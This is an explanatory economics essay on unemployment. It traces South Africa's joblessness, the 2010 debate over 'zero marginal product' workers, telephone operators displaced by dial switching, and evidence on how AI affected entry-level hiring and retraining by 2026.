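Employers may also overlook people who live nearby. Bassier found that workers usually move between a small number of connected firms, and that firms partly disregard the many unemployed people who could fill their jobs. This favours applicants who have already worked at a firm the employer knows. Most unemployed South Africans have never had a job, so they have no past employer that a firm might know and few if any former colleagues to recommend them.

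### Why the jobless have not built an economy of their own

In theory, people whom employers reject could still work for one another. In a township with thousands of unemployed residents, one could bake bread, another could repair roofs and a third could look after children. Many people do make a living this way. About 3.1 million South Africans worked in small, unregistered businesses in 2023, according to BER. But more than twice as many people were unemployed, and the informal sector lost another 98,000 jobs in the third quarter of 2026.

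Apartheid governments suppressed Black-owned businesses. Kingdon and Knight describe harsh licensing and zoning rules, official campaigns urging white customers to boycott Black traders, and special police squads that pursued informal businesses. Slum clearances destroyed the places where many of these businesses operated. The government began lifting the restrictions in the mid-1980s, but some local rules survived into the 1990s. People who grew up under the restrictions had little chance to learn to run a business or build contacts with suppliers and customers.

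Land is another obstacle. In many poorer countries, people without wages can work on the family's farm. South Africa's white minority governments reserved most farmland for white owners, which left many rural families with too little land for an extra worker to produce much more. In the townships, someone who wants to start a bakery may be unable to find suitable premises, reliable services or a bank that will lend them the money for an oven.

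Crime makes small businesses riskier still. Kingdon and Knight list it among the reasons why so few exist, as do Banerjee and colleagues. A shopkeeper who earns 3,000 rand a month and loses 10,000 rand of stock in a robbery has lost more than three months' income, and the risk may keep others from opening a shop. Foreign traders also face xenophobic attacks. Daily Trust reports that several Nigerian-owned businesses, some of which employed South Africans, closed or moved after such attacks in 2026.

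A small business that overcomes these obstacles still has to compete with large firms. Just over 0.5% of South African companies employ most of the country's formal workers, while those with fewer than 50 staff employ only 16.5%, according to Daily Investor. A bread factory can sell a loaf for less than a township baker spends on ingredients and fuel. The baker's unemployed neighbours have the least money, so they have good reason to buy the factory's bread. A local tailor likewise has to compete with clothes imported from China.

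Lack of money among customers limits even the work that large firms cannot do more cheaply, such as repairing roofs and minding children. Residents need cash for food, electricity and fares, which they mostly buy from firms outside the township, so most of the money they receive soon leaves. If they spend a share s of every rand with local informal businesses, and the people who earn it do the same, then

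**local informal income = money from outside × s ÷ (1 − s).**

Suppose a township receives 1 million rand a month in wages earned elsewhere, pensions and other state payments. If residents spend 20% of all their income locally, including what they earn from each other, informal businesses take in 250,000 rand a month. Even if the businesses bought no supplies from outside the township, that would provide only 125 people with 2,000 rand each. If residents spent 50% locally, informal income would be 1 million rand, enough for 500 people. This calculation leaves out saving, as well as barter and favours, which need no cash but require each person to want what the other can offer.

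The same arithmetic may help explain why informal work is much more common in Benin and Kenya than in South Africa. Where fewer large firms make and sell cheap goods, people buy more from small traders, who then spend more of their own income with other small traders. Jobless South Africans could copy this by avoiding supermarkets, but each household would pay more for its food, and most of the benefit would go to its neighbours.

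## The workers called unemployable after the 2008 recession

South Africa's mass unemployment has lasted for decades. In 2010 and 2011 some economists expected high unemployment to last in the United States too, and events since then have tested their prediction.

In November 2010, well over a year after the recession ended, 9.8% of the US labour force was unemployed. More than 40% of the 15 million people looking for work had been without a job for over six months, the highest share since the Second World War, according to *10 Percent Unemployment Forever* (Cowen and Lemke, 2011). Tyler Cowen argued that many of them were "zero marginal product" workers. In Marginal Revolution's *Cowen and Lemke, on employment*, he and Jayme Lemke define these as people whose output, though not necessarily zero, is worth less than the cost of training, employing and insuring them. An employer would not hire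 them even at a zero wage.

Cowen thought this described only some of the unemployed. He gave a hypothetical example with an unemployment rate of 9.5% and a normal rate of 5.5%. If his theory explained half of the difference, zero marginal product workers would make up 2% of the labour force, or about 3 million people.

### Why Cowen thought firms could do without them

By the third quarter of 2010, US output was less than 1% below its pre-recession level, but employment was still about 5% below. In Marginal Revolution's *Zero marginal product workers* (2010), Cowen asked what an owner should conclude after firing ten people and seeing no fall in output. He suggested starting from the assumption that the fired workers had produced nothing.

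Two other patterns seemed to fit. In the second quarter of 2009, hours worked fell at an annual rate of 7.9% while output per hour rose at 8.4%, as it would if firms were dismissing their least productive staff. Unemployment was about 16% among people who had not finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates. Cowen and Lemke thought employers had not bothered to find out which workers were worth keeping during the boom, and that the recession forced them to.

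Cowen distinguished two versions of the theory. In the pessimistic one, the workers lack useful abilities and need extensive retraining or permanent help. In the optimistic one, they lack something to work with, such as a manager's attention or a new building to clean. A second janitor is useless in a half-empty office but worth hiring when another office opens. The optimistic version predicts that jobs will recover very quickly once the economy expands.

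Cowen and Lemke also wrote that unemployment would fall to 5% in 2014 if hiring continued at the unusually high rate of December 2010. If the economy instead added 150,000 jobs a month, employment might not return to its 2007 level until 2024. They wrote that the era of low unemployment might be over "for a long time to come", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *An Era Of High Unemployment* (2011).

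### How much the lost workers had produced

The economist Scott Sumner saw no puzzle in the figures. In The Money Illusion's *How plausible is the zero marginal product of workers hypothesis*, he pointed out that output per worker normally grows by about 2% a year. Over two and a half years, output should therefore have risen by about 5% if nobody had lost a job. It had fallen by 0.7% instead, so the missing workers had cost the economy a lot. Their productivity relative to the average worker's is roughly

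**share of expected output lost ÷ share of jobs lost.**

The answer depends on how fast productivity would otherwise have grown. In late 2010, output was 0.7 percent below its level before the recession.

| Assumed productivity growth | Expected output with no job losses | Lost workers' output relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 100 | about 14% |
| 1% a year | 102.5 | about 60% |
| 2% a year | 105.1 | about 110% |

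Sumner thought the people who lost their jobs were somewhat less skilled than those who kept them, and that productivity growth had probably slowed because firms were investing less. Cowen replied, in Marginal Revolution's *Sumner and Krugman on zero MP workers* (2011), that nobody could take normal growth for granted in a crisis. But growth of only 1% a year is enough to make the workers who lost their jobs look fairly ordinary. In standard models, an extra worker adds about two thirds of average output, because machines and buildings account for the rest.

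National totals also hide differences between industries. A reader of Econlib (2011) noted that construction firms had cut both output and jobs, while manufacturers could produce more without hiring. Total output could therefore recover while builders stayed out of work, even if they were as good at building as before.

Many employees also do work that increases sales only later, such as improving a product or setting up a new branch. The economist Garett Jones suggested that firms had dismissed these workers to save cash. Their absence would not reduce sales for a year or two, so they would appear to have produced nothing.

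### Too few customers, or wages that were too high

Paul Krugman blamed weak demand. He noted that unemployment had roughly doubled at every level of education, and argued that a recession that exposed weak workers should have hurt them much more than others. Cowen answered that a doubling still added far more percentage points to the unemployment rate of the least educated. Robert Hall's *The Long Slump* (2011) formally modeled the demand explanation. In the model, employers do not hire all available workers because they have too few customers and interest rates cannot fall below zero to revive spending.

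Bryan Caplan, another critic of Cowen's theory, pointed out in Econlib (2011) that under the demand explanation, too, an extra worker's marginal product is zero as long as the firm cannot sell what that worker makes. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the problem would disappear when spending recovered. Cowen replied that he had always considered both explanations partly right.

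Caplan attributed the high unemployment to wages not having fallen. He thought that cutting real labour costs by 5% to 10% would quickly bring unemployment down to 4%. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *The importance of locking in full employment for the long haul*, wages before adjusting for inflation had indeed hardly fallen despite the large rise in unemployment.

Cowen and Lemke asked why the unemployed did not offer to work for less. Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's fellow blogger at Marginal Revolution, answered in *ZMP v. Sticky Wages* (2011) that the main obstacle was firms' reluctance to cut the pay of people who already had jobs. He imagined offering employers the chance to replace a randomly chosen employee with a similar unemployed person at 15% lower pay, without upsetting anyone else. He thought employers would accept, but Cowen thought they would refuse. Tabarrok also noted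 that most people in even the worst-hit groups had jobs, and he doubted that the unemployed people in those groups were very different.

Caplan also argued that low-skilled Americans were more productive than the typical worker in a poor country, where employers profit from hiring such workers despite the cost of managing them. Americans could at least work as drivers or housekeepers, as many people in those countries do. But a supervisor's time costs much more in the United States, which weakens the comparison. A worker who needs an hour of supervision a day may be worth hiring where that hour costs $2 but not where it costs $30.

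Donald Boudreaux replied on Cafe Hayek with an argument from comparative advantage. In his example, Suzie gives up two fish for every banana she grows, then becomes so good at fishing that she gives up 100. The most she would pay Joe for a banana rises from two fish to 100, although Joe has not changed, so better workers elsewhere can make a low-skilled worker more valuable. But if many people can grow bananas, competition may keep the price close to two fish, and Joe may be unable to cover the cost of selling to her.

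### Kling's weaker version

Arnold Kling, who blogged alongside Caplan, accepted on Econlib that the employment of people in poor countries refuted the idea of workers with zero marginal product, but he thought many Americans' output could still be well below American wages. Econlib's *More on ZMP* (2011) gives his definition of such workers as people who produce too little to be worth the expense of hiring and supervising them.

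Health insurance was one such expense. If a worker produces $25,000 a year and insurance costs the employer $15,000, only $10,000 is left for wages. If the worker values the insurance at $5,000, the job is worth $15,000 to them, and they might turn it down even though the employer is paying out everything they produce.

David Henderson, another economist on the site, replied in Econlib (2011) that there was a wide gap between a typical American wage of $15 an hour and the $2 or less common in poor countries. A 25% cut would still leave $11.25. Kling said he did not know how large a cut people needed to take, only that it was large for those who wanted work suited to their long-term strengths. If they accepted other work, such as driving a truck, they might not need a pay cut.

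Kling's main explanation was that finding new uses for people takes time. He compared the economy to a building site where the manager has discovered a serious mistake in the plans. Until there is a new plan, the workers have nothing useful to do, however skilled they are. He also believed that machines had been replacing workers for years and that the housing boom had hidden this. Still, he said he would probably bet on lower unemployment over the next few years than Cowen and Lemke expected.

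By the end of the debate, Caplan accepted that some people are not worth employing. He denied only that their share of healthy adults had risen much since unemployment was last at 5% (*Final Points on ZMP*, Bet On It).

### Yudkowsky and Gwern on Germany, Australia and laundry

In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why jobs had not returned in the United States if they had in other countries with similar technology. German unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, after labour market reforms, although Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States. Australian employment did not fall at all, which he linked to the central bank keeping total spending growing steadily. He concluded that something had gone wrong with re-employment itself, and suggested causes including licensing rules, the loss of benefits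 when people earn more, and employers' fear of lawsuits.

He also described a version of Cowen's theory in which a few bad workers make the others unemployable. Ten long-term unemployed applicants might look the same on paper. Nine would each earn an employer $6 an hour after all costs, but the tenth would cause $70 of damage an hour. An employer who chose at random would lose $1.60 an hour on average, so none of the ten would get the job. Better references would solve the problem for nine of them.

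The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it is to employ some people. Yudkowsky had asked why a young man with an IQ of 70 could not do laundry, as many people once did. Gwern answered that somebody would have to spend weeks teaching him to read labels, separate fabrics and treat stains, and that customers would have to trust him with their clothes and privacy. The work may not be worth this trouble. Another participant observed that well-off people pay $40 or $50 extra for a no-iron shirt because dropping off and collecting shirts is a nuisance, even though a laundry would clean and iron an ordinary one for 99 cents.

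Gwern suggested that Australia had benefited from selling raw materials to China and limiting its supply of workers, but admitted not knowing enough about Germany. Another participant said that German statistics counted people on benefits as employed if they had temporary jobs paying one euro an hour, which would exaggerate the improvement. Gwern also argued that a boom can change who is worth hiring. In a property bubble, it may be worth paying even a very unreliable person to stand on the pavement in a costume and advertise houses. Automatic cash registers also let a shop hire people it would not trust with an open till.

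Yudkowsky objected that employers in 1920 had the same reasons to distrust such a worker, so these costs could not explain a new rise in unemployment. He also thought that a person who finds work in any boom is not unemployable. His objections are strong against the claim that automation had caused the rise in American unemployment, but weaker against Gwern's narrower point, because even in good times some workers may cost more to train and supervise than they produce. Gwern did not claim to know how many of the unemployed were in that position.

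### What happened to American employment

Unemployment kept falling for almost a decade, reaching 5% in late 2015 and 3.6% in April 2019, a 50-year low (Michel 2019, *Low-Income Americans Benefit Most From Strong Economy*). That was almost 2 points below the 5.5% rate that Cowen had used as normal in his example.

People giving up their search cannot explain the fall in unemployment, because employment also recovered. Among people aged 25 to 54, an age group with few students or pensioners, the employment rate fell from 79.7% in December 2007 to about 75% in 2010. It had risen to 78.2% by the start of 2017, according to official figures quoted by a reader of The Money Illusion's *Almost no labor market slack* (2017), and passed 80% in 2019.

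Even economists who blamed weak demand underestimated how many people could still find work. In *Where are these jobs coming from*, a post on The Money Illusion, Sumner admitted that he had expected unemployment to level off at around 4.5%. Federal Reserve officials predicted the same rate in September 2016 for the end of 2018.

Unemployment rose to almost 15% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, but was below 4% again within two years. In 2023 the employment rate for ages 25 to 54 reached almost 81%. Many of those laid off in 2020 were waiting to return to their old jobs, so the speed of the recovery is weak evidence about people whom employers had rejected. The later gains are better evidence, especially the rise in employment among disabled people, many of whom had not been looking for work.

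These figures rule out the pessimistic version of Cowen's theory as an explanation for most of the unemployment of 2010, because employers eventually hired as large a share of people as before, even though there was no huge retraining programme. The figures do not distinguish the optimistic version from the demand explanation, since both predicted that jobs would return when the economy grew, but the recovery was much slower than the optimistic version suggested. Caplan's proposed wage cut turned out to be unnecessary, because unemployment fell below 4% while wages were rising.

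### Which groups gained most

Disadvantaged groups lose more than others when unemployment rises and gain more when it falls. Aaronson, Daly and colleagues (2019) found in *Okun Revisited* that when the white unemployment rate rises by 1 percentage point, the rates for Black and Hispanic Americans rise by well over 1 point on average. The reverse is roughly true when unemployment falls, and other labour market measures show the same pattern. Annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show how large the difference was after the 2008 recession.

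| Unemployment rate | 2010 | 2019 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.7% | 3.3% | 5.4 |
| Hispanic | 12.5% | 4.3% | 8.2 |
| Black | 16.0% | 6.1% | 9.9 |
| No high school diploma, age 25 and over | 14.9% | 5.4% | 9.5 |
| College degree, age 25 and over | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.6 |

Employers thus hired many people from the groups that Cowen's theory seemed to fit best. But the Black unemployment rate was about 1.8 times the white rate in 2019, as it had been in 2010. When demand was strong, the obstacles behind that ratio, such as discrimination or poor schools, kept fewer people out of work, but Black workers still faced a higher risk of unemployment than white workers.

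### People who stayed out of work

As in the areas hit by Chinese imports, the employment rate could recover even if some people who had lost jobs didn't find another, because by 2019 younger workers had replaced some of the older ones in the figures. Cowen had described older graduates as particularly stuck once unemployed, and some of them may never have worked again.

Long unemployment may also have made some people harder to employ. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech that it could damage workers' skills and their attachment to the labour force (Federal Reserve, 2012). Because the recovery was too slow, someone who could have worked in 2009 might by 2015 have produced less than it cost to employ them.

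About one in five people aged 25 to 54, or roughly 25 million, had no job even in 2019. Many were raising children, studying or too ill to work, and some were between jobs. The employment figures do not show how many of the rest would have cost an employer more than they produced. Caplan and Cowen agreed that such people exist, and the 3 million in Cowen's example could be among the 25 million.

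## Workers displaced by technology, from telephone operators to AI

After the 2008 recession, the share of Americans with jobs eventually returned to its earlier level, and employers often hired for the same kinds of work they had cut. But when a machine takes over an occupation, the people who did it have to find a different kind of work. Two economists have traced what happened to thousands of American telephone operators after machines replaced them between the world wars.

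### How the dial replaced the operator

In 1920, a telephone caller gave a number to an operator, almost always a young woman, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work became harder as cities grew. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has almost 50 million. In 1919, AT&T, which ran most of the network, began installing mechanical switches that callers operated themselves with a rotary dial. By 1940, 60% of its telephones had dials.

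About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators in 1920. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.) Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women did the job at some point, including almost 14% of white women born in the United States around 1900.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched to dial telephones. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually switched all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 such cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not, before and after the change. Similar places sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, 15 years before Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away.

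The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where other jobs were plentiful. But city size explained the company's choices far better than anything else the researchers measured, and they adjusted for size. Young women's employment had also followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the switch.

The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched to automatic dialing. Telephone companies still needed some operators for long-distance and emergency calls, but they preferred experienced ones.

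### What happened to the operators

To learn what the operators did next, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses taken ten years apart. This is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. The researchers solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach old census records to their ancestors' pages. A user who knows a grandmother's maiden name may already have linked her records from before and after she married.

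This gave them about 27,000 operators. They compared each one, where possible, with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, so that a local slump would not be mistaken for an effect of the dial. They also gave more weight to the kinds of women less likely to appear on the website.

| Age at first census | Still operators ten years later in cities that did not switch | Effect of the switch on being an operator | Effect on having any job |
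|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | about 17% | −5 points | −3 points (could be zero) |
| 21–25 | about 25% | −8 points | −3 points (could be zero) |
| 26 and over | about 40% | −12 points | −7.5 points |

Most of the youngest operators would have left within ten years anyway, so they had less to lose. Women over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job. For every 100 of them, 12 fewer were still operators ten years after the first census, and seven or eight fewer had any job. This suggests that most who lost the career did not find another job that lasted.

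The operators who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, their occupations paid about 5% less than those of comparable operators in cities without dial telephones. The true loss may have been larger. The censuses did not record wages before 1940, so the researchers used the typical pay in each occupation, which does not show whether a woman earned less than others doing the same work.

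A government survey from the time had similar results. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 51 (65%) were working a year later, 18 of them for the telephone company. That is almost the same as the share of displaced workers who had found new jobs by January 2026. Many of the operators had been unemployed for a while and now earned less.

The results for older operators may not apply fully to workers today. Many people then expected women to stop working when they married, and some of the operators who left employment may have wanted to leave. On the other hand, most women in the "26 and over" group were still decades from retirement, so they had more time to start again than a displaced worker of 58 has.

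### What happened to the next generation

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch fared much better. Among those aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job did not measurably change. The margin of error on the share with any job is about 0.8 points either way, so it could have fallen by as much as the share working as operators, though that is unlikely.

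Growth in other occupations almost exactly replaced the lost jobs. The share of employed young women working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Jobs in beauty parlours and operating office machines made up most of the rest. Teenagers moved mainly into restaurant work, which paid less, while women in their early twenties were more likely to become secretaries, who earned about as much as operators.

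Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for this recovery. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they switched to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so the switch probably did little to help other businesses grow. Young women did not seem to be taking jobs from other groups. Their wages did not clearly fall, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a 10% change.

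The researchers favour the explanation that employers found new uses for the young women who were now available. Typing and secretarial jobs grew mostly in industries that had not previously employed such workers in that city. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. But the evidence is indirect, and the researchers did not find the same pattern in restaurant work.

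The recovery also depended on local conditions. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at its start, young women's employment fell after the switch. Their employment also seems to have recovered less well in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men.

As in the areas hit by Chinese imports, much of the adjustment came from a new generation doing different work. The change also affected only one occupation, which provided about 2% of young women's jobs in a typical city, and offices were hiring more and more women at the time.

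### Technological displacement since 1980

More recent evidence also suggests that losing a job to technology harms workers more than losing one for other reasons. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs, used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. For each decade, the economists identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology, then compared people displaced from these occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never lost a job.

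Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that people displaced by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their loss of pay in the new job was over 3% larger. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew by 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers and by nearly 10 points less than those of people who had never lost a job. About half of the gap with people who had never lost a job was therefore specific to displacement by technology.

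Mei and Rindels think the extra loss occurs mainly because technology makes a person's skills less valuable to every employer. A bookkeeper whose firm goes bankrupt can do the same work elsewhere, but one whose firm buys accounting software may find that other firms have bought it too. Many people in this position move to more routine jobs that require less analysis and less contact with people.

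Recessions added about three weeks to the extra time that workers displaced by technology spent looking for work, compared with other displaced workers, and 5 percentage points to their extra risk of leaving the labour force. Young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as others displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more easily.

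The economists classified people by occupation, so some of those they counted as displaced by technology must have lost their jobs for other reasons. That would make the estimated effect of technology too small. But people in declining occupations may have had fewer qualifications or lived in weaker local economies, which would make the estimate too large unless the economists fully adjusted for such differences.

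### What AI had done to employment by late 2026

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

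They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, 100 jobs there would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

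Several findings point to AI as a cause. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's AI model Claude to do tasks for them, and there was no such pattern in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

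Other findings suggest that AI's effect may be smaller than 19%:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose job prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
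- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground before ChatGPT existed. Their relative position was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, however, so a return to normal cannot explain the later fall.
- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole economy. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers write that most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration.

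Remote work is another possible cause, because it may make new staff harder to train. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did not find this in their payroll data. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

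Estimates for the whole economy vary. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports another Goldman Sachs calculation, which subtracts the jobs AI eliminates from those it supports. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people never being hired and names AI as one possible cause.

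The two estimates suggest that AI caused only part of the shortfall. If it had eliminated 16,000 jobs a month since ChatGPT came out, the total by November 2026 would be about 770,000, or about half of the 1.5 million. Higher interest rates could explain the rest, or the pre-pandemic trend might have ended anyway.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on how people actually use Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations, especially among the lowest paid. The ADP data, by contrast, show little difference in base pay.

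The results on employment are easier to reconcile. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among them would reduce an occupation's total employment by less than 2%, which a study that combines all ages could easily miss.

### Jobs that employers never offer

Employers seem to have reduced young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their employer in a given year, and this decline was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest than where it was lowest. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found a similar pattern in national data for all ages. Since language models arrived, people whose work was highly exposed to AI had become less likely to find a job relative to others,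 but no more likely to lose one. The two Federal Reserve economists estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that this has raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million.

Suppose an office has 100 staff, and ten leave each year. If it stops hiring, it will have 80 after two years without dismissing anyone. The 20 people it would have hired have not lost a job, so the government's survey of displaced workers does not count them. Most of those who have never worked cannot claim unemployment benefits, and all 20 may never know the jobs would have existed.

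Any fall in hiring also shows up first among the young, because workers aged 22 to 25 started fairly recently, while most people in their forties were hired years ago. A general slowdown in hiring could therefore explain part of the age difference in the ADP data. But it should have affected young people in less exposed occupations too, and their employment grew. More of the exposed occupations require a degree, so they depend more on hiring people aged 22 or over. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among people aged 18 to 21.

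Someone who never gets an entry-level job loses less than a displaced worker in some ways. They have no special skills from a long-held job that could become worthless, and they have 40 years to benefit from learning something else. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators found other work. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, other work has not fully made up for the decline so far. Their total employment fell by about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026, while that of every older group rose. The data do not show what the missing workers are doing. Some may be studying or working for employers outside the sample.

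Goldman Sachs's finding that young people recover well from technological displacement is only partly reassuring, because those people had already held a job. In South Africa, where most of the unemployed have never worked, employers often overlook applicants without work experience. Entry-level jobs also teach things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as how to deal with an angry client or tell when a figure looks wrong. In the ADP data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on such knowledge.

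The cost of training can make employers reluctant to hire beginners, even if they will need experienced staff later. Suppose a junior accountant earns $50,000 a year and produces work worth $50,000 after other costs. After two years, the accountant is worth $90,000 a year to the firm and earns $80,000. If AI takes over part of the junior work and the rest is worth only $30,000, the firm loses $20,000 a year for two years, then gains $10,000 a year. The accountant has to stay another four years for the firm to break even. If most people leave sooner, the firm will try to hire accountants trained elsewhere. It could offer beginners $30,000 instead, which is well above the minimum wage, but many graduates would not accept that salary or could not live on it.

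If every firm does this, experienced accountants will become scarce and their pay will rise. That gives firms more reason to train people, although they may prefer new graduates to those who were not hired several years earlier. A few years of weak hiring could therefore leave one generation worse off than those before and after it. Lasting low employment is more likely if weak hiring continues for many years and other occupations do not expand enough, as seems to have happened in the cities hit hardest by the Depression.

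The next few years will show whether the missing young workers catch up. In the ADP data, employment among people aged 26 to 30 grew by about 5 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. By 2030, everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 will be in or near that age group. If many of them are still missing from exposed occupations and have not found work elsewhere, the gap at entry will have persisted into their late twenties.

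### Who is poorly placed to change jobs

Many people in occupations exposed to AI could probably cope with losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rated 356 occupations, covering almost 96% of US workers, on characteristics that make it easier to move to another job. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of all workers in the study, were in occupations with high exposure and low ability to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative work.

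The jobs exposed to AI include the kinds that replaced telephone operating. A woman who could not become an operator in 1930 might become a typist instead, but a typist laid off today would find that AI can do much of the work in other offices too.

The 6.1 million figure is not a forecast of job losses, because AI may change an occupation without eliminating it. The ratings describe the average worker in each occupation, so a 60-year-old engineer with no savings may be in a worse position than a 25-year-old clerk who lives with parents. They also compare workers with one another, so they do not show how many jobs will be available for people who need new work.

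### Does retraining help?

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines the main federal training programme for people who have lost jobs or have low incomes. The programme pays for courses such as nursing degrees and data analysis. Using records from 2012 to 2023, the researchers matched trainees, across about 108,000 periods of training, with similar people who received only job-search help. They classed occupations as exposed to AI if their tasks suited machine learning.

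Among people from exposed occupations, those who trained earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or $5,880 a year, in 2010 dollars. This is a large gain for people who had averaged about $40,000 a year. At that rate, a course that cost $20,000 in fees and lost pay would pay for itself in about three and a half years. It would be worthwhile even for the paper-mill technician with four years left before retirement, if it led to a job with the average gain.

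People who trained for another exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who trained for other kinds of work. Even so, the researchers estimate that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations can move to higher-paying jobs that involve more AI.

These results show little about how to get people back to work, because the sample includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three quarters after it. It therefore excludes anyone who trained and never found a job. Caseworkers also helped decide who received training, and they may have chosen people more likely to do well. Most of the records predate ChatGPT, so many of the trainees had left routine office jobs vulnerable to ordinary software.

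Mei and Rindels found that people who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing a job to technology were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again, and their wages grew by about 2 points more over ten years. But people who sign up for a course may be more determined or have more money than those who don't, so the course may explain only part of the difference.

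In the federal programme, most of the gains came from the latest years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and his co-authors suggest that a certificate is most useful when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. If so, the same courses would help less at a time when AI was reducing hiring.

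## If AI makes most people less productive relative to machines

In the cases so far, people without work were competing with other people, or with machines that could do only some kinds of work. A would-be telephone operator could become a typist instead, but AGI could do both jobs. Whether people would still have work then depends on how much it costs to use AI for a task and on what else the same AI could be doing.

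### Scarce compute

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If they swap, the AI produces $1,000, so the human would have to produce more than $1,200 as an engineer to make the total higher. Otherwise, it makes sense for the human to work as the doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much in that job.

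Many technologists reply that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that plentiful AI would also make society richer, and the extra spending would keep raising the value of AI's best uses. This requires demand for those uses to grow at least as fast as compute. Suppose it grows more slowly, and the value of the best remaining use of the same compute falls from $2,000 to $300. A fifth of that compute can match the human doctor's $200 of work. Using it for the appointment once meant giving up $400 of engineering, but now means giving up only $60 of other output. Patients then have no reason to pay the human doctor more than $60, although the human's comparative advantage is still in medicine.

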